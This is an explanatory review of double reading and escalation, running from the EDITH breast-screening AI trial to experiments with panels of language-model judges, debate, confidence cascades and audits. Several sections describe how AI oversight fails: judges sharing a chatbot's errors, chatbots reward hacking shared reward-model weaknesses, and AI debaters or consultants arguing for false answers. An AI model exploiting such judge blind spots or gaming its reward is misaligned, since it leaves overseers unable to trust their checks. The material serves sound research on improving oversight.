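EDITH, a British trial, will compare two uses of AI with ordinary double reading. The planned enrolment is 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day has the same reading arrangement.

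| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then AI |
| AI first | One person if the AI's score is low, two if it is high |

Disagreements about recall go to human arbitrators. In the AI-first group, the readers know the AI's result, and a very high score always leads to arbitration. The AI therefore affects both how many people read each case and what they decide, so EDITH won't separate the two effects any better than MASAI did. But it will compare replacement and triage against the same standard at the same centres.

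Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random from those approved for the trial (five, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*). Women whose mammograms the AI can't read will get two human readers but stay in their assigned group for the analysis. The results should therefore be closer to those of a whole screening programme than the results of Warren and colleagues or GEMINI, which left such women out.

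The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers will test whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and whether it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. They will also measure arbitration, workload, costs and, later, interval cancers.

Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The registration listed May as the planned start. New centres may first have a short practice period in which two people read each mammogram and can also consider the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). There are no results yet. If enrolment ends in November 2028 as planned, the three-year follow-up of the last women enrolled will run until late 2031.

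The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

The evidence on arbitration probably applies fairly well to AI outputs. People can dismiss an AI reviewer's correct flags on chatbot answers for much the same reasons as on mammograms, especially if the flag has no explanation or the AI lacks context they have. A trial of an AI reviewer should therefore include the people who will decide what to do with its flags.

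The need to check thresholds carries over too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024. The system initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold on images from 2016, and the services had since begun to use newer machines. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A new version of a chatbot could similarly make an AI reviewer's threshold unsuitable, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

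The size of the AI's contribution is much less likely to carry over from mammography to chatbot answers. A mammogram comes from an X-ray machine, and the way a tumour develops has nothing to do with the blind spots of the AI that looks for it. But an AI that reviews a chatbot's answer may be built on the same language model as the chatbot or trained on much of the same text. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the chatbot may repeat it and the reviewer may pass it. Such a reviewer can miss the chatbot's most typical errors even when it works alone.

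Developers may also train a chatbot on an AI reviewer's verdicts. This rewards harmful answers that the reviewer wrongly passes, so the chatbot may learn to produce more of them, whereas tumours don't adapt to whoever reads the scans. A reviewer that performed well before such training therefore needs testing again, by comparing its verdicts on the chatbot's new outputs with a separate check of the same outputs.

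## Experiments with panels of language-model judges

A developer can also build a panel entirely from AI systems. A *language-model judge* is a language model given an AI system's output and instructions for grading it. It may mark an answer right or wrong, give it a score, or pick the better of two answers, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against. In a panel, several models grade the same output separately, and a program takes a majority vote or averages their scores. Blinding is easy because each judge sees only what the program sends it. But blinded judges can still make the same mistakes, and several experiments have measured how often they do.

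### The original case for panels

In early 2024 researchers who used a single judge usually chose OpenAI's GPT-4, which was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one set of tests, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer and decided whether the model was correct, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows agreement with human annotators (kappa) on three collections of questions.

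| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Command R | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the price. However, it barely improved on Haiku alone, which did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA, so nearly all of the gain came from dropping GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions. When the researchers told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

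The panel had a clearer advantage in fairness. On one set of harder questions, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. In a panel of three, a judge that favours its own answers has only a third of the votes.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. SNLI used the same task with other sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judges chose which of two explanations better fitted a situation. Each of these three sets had 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the most common human label counted as right. The fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers, one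 of which the benchmark marks as right.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

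The correlation on the main set is close to the 0.41 calculated earlier for GPT-4o and Claude when they screened research abstracts. The last row shows how much the correlation weakens a majority vote more directly than the effective number does. For that row, Kohli simulated judges that erred independently of one another but confused the labels as often as the real judges did at each of three difficulty levels.

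Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. On the main set, panels of five had an average effective number of 1.96, 90% of the figure for all nine. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge made the majority vote more accurate. The largest improvement, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items on the main set, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of those, they split between the two wrong labels, so an arbitrator who could only choose between their verdicts could not have picked the correct label.

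Better vote weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes, closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, which also used the measured error correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli therefore considers it unstable and excludes it when reporting that better weighting closes at most 11% of the gap.

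Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three sentence tests with 32 judges. Their effective number by Kohli's measure was still only 2.0 to 2.2. The judges' votes reproduced the split among the 100 human labels about as well as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would. On 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, another panel of 32 reproduced the split about as well as 1.5 people would. A large AI panel is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of human raters for measuring how far people disagree.

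### How far to trust these numbers

Some of the judges' shared "mistakes" were probably reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people had disagreed about most, and that third included 36 of the 51 main-set items that every judge got wrong. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of people agreed with the panel's wrong answer.

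Ambiguity can't explain everything, though, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. In about half of the 51 cases, the judges also chose "contradiction" where people had chosen something else, which looks more like a shared tendency than random error.

Like ambiguity, a few errors in the answer key can make accurate judges look highly correlated. Suppose nine independent judges each choose the better of two answers 95% of the time, but 3% of the key is wrong. On those items, nearly all the judges would be marked wrong together. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.33, and the nine would appear equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges.

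However, a majority vote of those nine judges would match the faulty key on 97% of items, compared with 92% for each judge alone. Kohli's panel on RewardBench did worse than its best member. Wrong labels may have inflated the correlation, but they don't explain why voting helped so little.

The comparison slightly favors the best judge over the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same items used to score it. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A team with no trusted answers has to pick a judge without knowing which is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the main set, 4.5 points less than the panel, so a panel offers some protection against a bad choice. A team with several hundred trusted answers can look for its best judge instead, which on SNLI would have been 6.5 points more accurate than voting.

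All four tests also ask for a choice between two or three labels. Judges that write a critique of a long answer or look for bugs may make less similar errors. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tries another kind of task. Its committees accept database code only if every judge approves it (the either-flags rule), and their verdicts are checked by running the code.

Kohli estimates that ten human labellers have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three sentence sets, about twice that of the nine models, and suggests that the models' shortfall is specific to AI. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100, which treats the labellers as interchangeable and so misses any similarity between particular people who consistently think alike. The answer key also favours people, because it counts a mistake that most of them share as the right answer. Human reviewers can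 be just as correlated on other tasks. For example, the two radiologists who read each mammogram in the Dutch programme had an error correlation of about 0.54.

### Protection against a judge that fails alone

Acharya and colleagues studied panels that give scores instead of labels. They had 13 models of up to 675 billion parameters score answers from three benchmarks. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on the third.

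Those figures are not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because they describe the judges' scores, not their errors. Two perfect judges would make no errors, but their scores would have a correlation of 1. A closer comparison is whether two judges tend to come near the reference score on the same answers. Acharya and colleagues calculated this for two of the benchmarks and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which would make three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

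Accuracy improved sharply from one judge to three, and a fourth added little. The comparison included no panel larger than four, so only the step from three judges to four suggests that accuracy levels off. In Kohli's results, the effective number of judges also rose slowly after the first few were added, which makes the levelling-off more believable.

The study mainly aimed to replace simple averaging. Suppose three judges rate an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two give it 3, but the third produces garbled output, which the program records as 0. The average is 2, while the median is 3. When judges score several qualities at once, Acharya and colleagues use the *geometric median*, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets. It can reduce the influence of a judge whose individual scores look plausible but whose combination of scores is far from the others'.

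Most judges rarely produced garbled output. It affected 0.6% of scores on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed on 33% of items. To test the geometric median under worse conditions, the researchers replaced 30% of scores with random extreme values. A panel of three small judges then had a typical error of about 1.45 with averaging and 1.18 with the geometric median. A single judge 18 times the size of the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same conditions. With no corruption added, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the average's.

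Real failures may be easier to handle than the artificial ones. A program can recognise garbled output and rerun the judge, or reject a score outside the scale. The geometric median is more useful against failures that produce valid-looking scores, such as a judge that gives nearly everything top marks.

The median can't help when most of the judges are wrong in the same way. If all three give a bad answer 4, the average and the median are both 4. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), for example, three models scored the diagnoses that ten AI systems had made from 300 patient records. The three judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the average, but they were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers used 300 expert scores to correct for this, which they could not have done by combining the judges' scores in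 a different way.

### When a judge shares the author's mistakes

The judges in a panel may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, which covered 349 models and had mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

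A judge can miss more errors when it tends to choose the same wrong answers as the chatbot it reviews. For example, a chatbot might get 100 four-option questions wrong, and the judge might get 50 of the same questions wrong. If the judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, it would pass about 17 of the chatbot's errors if both models chose their wrong answers at random, and 30 if they chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50 questions.

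Kim and colleagues found that judges working this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that is wrong about a question marks the right answer as a mistake. An older judge may therefore be a poor choice for reviewing a newer, more accurate model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy instead of on how often each one gives each answer. If two independent models are right with probabilities *a* and *b* on questions with *m* options, and spread their wrong answers evenly, they will agree with probability

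ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree on 64.4% of them by this formula. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.38. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives every option, so a tiny difference between two nearly undecided models doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

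Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Better models may resemble good judges more, so the researchers controlled for true accuracy, and the link remained, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

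Excluding models made by the same company as the model being judged is therefore sensible but may not be enough. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. The risk is probably lower when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a judge that runs a program's tests doesn't have to rely on assumptions it shares with the model that wrote the program.

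Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers. The models in these studies and in Kohli's are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges. If the trend has continued, current judges make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

### Training a model against a panel

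A panel that grades answers well may be less useful for training. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit that model's errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Averaging the scores of several reward models makes this harder, but it helps less when the models share the same errors. If one of five models gives a bad answer two extra points, the average rises by 0.4. If all five do, the average rises by two points, and training favours the bad answer as strongly as it would with one reward model.

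In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) compared 25 reward models for each task and model size. They first trained five language models from scratch on general text (*pretraining*), changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. They then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

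Groups of five reward models were harder to exploit than a single one, and groups whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than groups whose members shared one. None of the groups eliminated reward hacking, and the reward models in each group all had the same weakness. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, models trained for summary quality made them too long, and chatbots trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

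A more recent experiment found that a panel can also pass on its false flags to models trained on its verdicts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned one point if the judge accepted its answer, nothing if the judge rejected it, and half a point for "I don't know". With strict settings, the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only 12 of the 750 training questions had such answers, but after training with a single strict judge, one model, Llama, refused to name 89% to 98% of the former capitals it could name before.

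A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and the models trained on its verdicts stopped naming 85% to 95% of the former capitals. The models had not forgotten these capitals. When the researchers prevented models trained with single strict judges from saying "I don't know", those models gave the right capital at least 90% of the time. The problem was not visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, so a developer would have to check the results for each kind of question separately.

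Errors in the other direction did less damage. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. The examples from Eisenstein and colleagues also involve length and format. The most dangerous shared errors in training may therefore be those that apply to a whole subject or style of answer, because the model can repeat them on new questions.

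### Which differences between judges help

Developers often choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. The evidence for this and other kinds of variety is mixed:

| What differs | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Average error correlation 0.39 across companies, 0.44 within them | Kohli |
| Company | Agreement on wrong answers 2 to 7 points lower | Kim and colleagues |
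| Base architecture | Agreement on wrong answers 8 points lower | Kim and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | Reward models agree less about a trained model's answers | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Order in which one judge sees the options | Overlap in errors rose in 37 of 91 cases | Li and colleagues |
| Members chosen for their measured errors | More varied errors and slightly higher accuracy | Li and colleagues |

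Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's main test, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. The company mattered more on RewardBench, where correlations were 0.11 higher between judges from the same company than between judges from different companies.

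It is hard to gain more from different pretraining seeds, because models from different companies already come from separate pretraining runs. Most pairs of models in Kohli's panel came from separate runs, yet the panel's effective number was still only about two. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even Mamba, an architecture radically different from the one behind most language models, might not produce sufficiently different errors.

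Kohli also tried new instructions, a different order of labels and more randomness in the judges' answers. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each judge had its own instructions. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that by changing the order of options for one judge at a time. The judge's answers changed, but its errors usually still overlapped with the other judges' errors more than they would have if its answers had changed at random.

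The most promising result comes from choosing judges by the errors they make. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two. On all four datasets, some replacement raised both the variety of the panel's errors (by 25% to 56% on their measure) and its accuracy (by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points). The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can evidently help a panel more than a stronger one whose mistakes other members already make. However, the researchers searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same items they used for the search, and a gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. A team that tries this should confirm the improvement on new items.

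Giving a judge better evidence may matter more than switching to a different model. Yue and Vance gave one of their judges the reference answers. After training with that judge, Llama kept answering questions about former capitals and scored 85.9 out of 100 on new questions from one dataset. With the same judge but no reference answers, its best score was about 82. Where there is no reference answer, a search engine or a program that runs the code might give a judge some of the same help.

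## Experiments on settling disagreements about AI outputs

A third reviewer who votes on a disputed output usually sees the same text as the first two and finds the same things difficult. In the invented panel with 20 hard outputs, each reviewer missed 70% of them, so a third vote on a disputed hard output would also be wrong 70% of the time.

An arbitrator can bring in new information. If one reviewer thinks a program has a bug, the arbitrator can run the program. When a reviewer objects to the dose in a medical answer, the arbitrator can look it up or ask the other reviewer why it seemed safe. This takes longer than voting, so it only makes sense for a fraction of outputs. Researchers have tested several ways of choosing those outputs and of deciding who is right.

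### Escalating what an AI judge is unsure about

An AI judge that gives a confidence score can trigger escalation without a second reviewer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of three judges that choose the better of two texts. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, goes first. If its confidence is too low, the item goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

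Models' estimates of their own confidence tend to be too high, so Jung and colleagues didn't rely on the judge's estimate. They showed the judge a few of one person's choices and had it predict that person's verdict on the new item. They repeated this with examples from up to five people and averaged the probabilities. Confidence is low when the predicted verdicts differ from person to person.

The threshold for "confident enough" comes from a sample of items that people have already judged:

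1. Collect human verdicts on a random sample, usually 500 items in these tests.
2. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, also 10% here.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the sample items on which the judge's confidence reaches it, and how many of those verdicts differ from the human ones.
4. From the two counts, calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible.
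5. Lower the threshold in small steps for as long as the bound stays at or below 10%, and keep the last threshold that passes.

For example, if 100 sample items reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on five, the bound is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the bound is just over 10%, and the search stops. The judge therefore has to agree with people more often on the sample than the target requires.

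In a cascade, each judge gets its own threshold, calculated from the sample items that the earlier judges were unsure about. Three judges share the 10% risk equally, which makes the test stricter, so each judge could have only four disagreements in 100 items.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, and the agreement target held in just over 90% of runs, as intended. The published percentages imply these shares of all items:

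| Items | Target agreement | Two cheaper judges | GPT-4 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 31% | 24% | 44% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| Auto-J, a mixed test set | 80% | 30% | 12% | 57% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons. The cascade reached a higher standard using mostly weaker judges, but it did so by leaving many items undecided, and someone still has to judge those.

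The saving also depends on how many people the judge simulates. With five, the cascade cost 43% less than giving GPT-4 the same five prompts for every item, but almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once per item. With one, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once per item and settled 61% of items, compared with 63% with five, so the extra prompts added little.

Even perfect confidence scores would leave some items undecided. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the error rate on all items and α is the target error rate. GPT-4 with five prompts disagreed with people on 21.5% of chatbot comparisons, so reducing disagreement to 15% would mean leaving at least 7.6% undecided. The cascade left 37% undecided, mainly because its confidence scores didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones very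 well.

Some of the undecided items may have no right answer. On average, 82% of human annotators chose the majority answer on items the cascade left undecided, compared with 90% on items it decided.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the sample. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The targets still held in more than 90% of runs, though at the 85% target the cascade settled only 55% of items.

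Larger changes can break such a guarantee. Kotte set similar thresholds for models that extracted information, classified text or answered questions, then moved them to other datasets. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target. These transfers were difficult because the models' overall error rate on the new data was already above the target. Still, a developer who releases a new chatbot or gains a new kind of user should collect fresh human verdicts and set the thresholds again.

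A judge can also have a high agreement rate and still miss every rare problem. A judge that passed everything would do this on a queue where 1% of outputs are harmful. The developer would need a separate target for harmful outputs, and a random sample of 500 outputs from that queue would contain only about five harmful ones. The guarantee is also limited to choices between two texts, although *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to larger sets.

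### Escalating to better evidence

An uncertain judge may need more information rather than a stronger model to take over. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small AI judges mark answers to factual questions without a reference answer. If a judge was unsure, a program searched the web and the judge marked the answer again using the top three results. If the judge was still unsure, it gave no verdict.

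With a tolerated error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of answers that one judge could settle from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, one of four question sets. A 20% error rate is too high for many uses. When the tolerated rate was 5%, no judge settled more than 21% of the answers in any set.

The search results made judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items, so the second attempt needs its own threshold. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the pages overlapped, but the error rate stayed below the target.

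### Debate before a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, reasoning that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Two groups, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, published the best-known experiments in 2024. Both found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, the wrong one half the time, and takes the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But many of the positive results came from tests in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters lacked that advantage, judges could do worse after a debate than when they answered directly.

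In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that consultancy is too easy to beat, because a judge who always hears both sides has an advantage over one who half the time hears only the wrong side. They also think the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. If an AI is usually honest, a judge who believes everything it says will be very accurate but provide no oversight.

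The preferred measure compares how strongly the judge believes an AI when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. In a small test with 100 school maths questions, debate gave the truthful side the largest advantage, while consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than an unaided judge did. These results support debate, but the test used easy questions and a single weak judge.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

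Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method that lets two AI advisers change their answers, unlike debaters, who have to defend their first answer even if they conclude it is wrong. The advisers read each other's reasoning, list every point on which they conflict and identify the stronger argument on each. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge makes the final decision.

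The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. Jiang and colleagues used only the questions on which the advisers disagreed and one was right, which gave 620 cases across two pairs of advisers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, averaged over the judges and question sets.

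| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always follow the better adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Joint discussion beat debate in ten of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. However, debate was a weak comparison because its judges scored slightly below chance. Exactly one of the two advisers was right on each question, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%.

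The other comparisons are less favourable to joint discussion. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when they read separate arguments without discussion. Always following the better adviser's first answer would also have beaten the average for joint discussion, although a team would have to know which adviser is better to do this.

Jiang and colleagues partly answered that objection by selecting questions so that each adviser was right about half the time. Always following the same adviser would therefore score about 50%. Joint discussion averaged 58.8% across the 12 combinations and debate averaged 42.4%, so discussion added something beyond identifying the stronger model.

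The judges contributed very little to these results. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were therefore answers the advisers had agreed on. On each question from Humanity's Last Exam, either GPT-4o or Claude, but not both, started with the right answer, yet the final answer was right less than 40% of the time. When the advisers settled on a wrong answer, they were usually too confident in it.

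With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, stronger judges did about three percentage points better after a debate than after a joint discussion. A judge who can follow the arguments may learn more from hearing the advisers disagree than from seeing the answer they agreed on. These models are all much weaker than today's, and a stronger pair of advisers might abandon fewer correct answers. A team that uses joint discussion should still show the arbitrator both original answers, so the arbitrator can see whether either answer changed.

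### Combining human and AI ratings

A team can also have people review some outputs and an AI review others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking AI outputs. They found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

An invented example shows when it helps to send people the outputs an AI reviewer is unsure about. Suppose the AI is confident about 7,000 of 10,000 outputs and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the other 3,000, for an overall accuracy of 84.5%. People are right on 80% of all outputs. If they are also right on 80% of the 3,000, sending them those outputs raises overall accuracy to 90.5%. If they are right on only 55% of the 3,000, overall accuracy falls to 83%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone. A team should therefore measure people's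 accuracy on the outputs it plans to send them, not on all outputs.

Another way to combine people and AI is to give people an AI assistant. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with an AI assistant did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues found that an AI assistant improved people's fact-checking, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues described. An arbitrator should therefore probably see the evidence before the AI's opinion.

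### Two ways a check can fail

Looking at evidence helps only if the check can expose the error and the person carries it out properly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat these as separate risks. Let *q* be the chance that a properly executed check passes a false claim, and *c* the chance that the person executes it properly. In the worst case, every botched check passes the false claim, and the overall chance of passing it is

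1 − c(1 − q).

One example is an AI-written conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once. An organiser checks one requirement at random. If the schedule breaks only one, the organiser will miss it 99% of the time, even without making mistakes in checking. If the organiser also gets one check in ten wrong, this rises to 99.1%, and it would take 332 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the broken requirement about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

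More checks also give a correct output more chances to be rejected by mistake. In another example, a person checks an AI's multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole calculation would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong result could pass 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time, reduce that to 3.3%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct result falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and nobody has tested the method with people.

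Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI questioned another about its answer. On GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct first answers without a change, and only 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Its approval was useful evidence that an answer was correct on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers. Before using an AI as an arbitrator, a team should test it on disputes as difficult as the ones it will have to settle.

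### Errors on which everyone agrees

If only disagreements go to arbitration, the arbitrator never sees mistakes that all the reviewers make, such as the unanimous errors of Kohli's nine AI judges. Confidence thresholds can also miss errors, because a judge can be confidently wrong. At the 85% target, Jung and colleagues' cascade contradicted the human label on about 9% of all chatbot comparisons without escalating them further.

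In the queue of 10,000 outputs with an error correlation of 0.4, both reviewers pass 9,133, of which roughly ten are harmful. A team that looked only at the disputed cases would miss these harmful outputs.

A random audit can estimate how many harmful outputs both reviewers passed. The team draws a random sample of the outputs that both passed, and someone examines it thoroughly. A single small audit is not very informative. If an audit of 500 outputs finds no harmful ones, there could still be about 50 among the 9,133, at the 95% confidence level.

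Audits become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose the team audits 500 agreed passes from each of ten such queues and finds six harmful outputs in the 5,000. That is a rate of 0.12%, or about 11 missed harmful outputs per queue (95% confidence interval 4 to 24). If the reviewers and arbitrator catch 90 harmful outputs per queue, their estimated sensitivity is 89% (range 79% to 96%).

Focusing an audit on risky outputs finds more errors for the same effort. For example, an AI score might select 1,000 of the 9,133 outputs, and those 1,000 might contain half of the missed harmful outputs. Auditing 500 of them would find two or three harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.6 in a random sample of 500 from all the outputs. To estimate the total, the team would count each find twice, because it audited half of the risky group, and add an estimate from a random sample of the rest. Without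 that second sample, the team could not detect harmful outputs outside the risky group.

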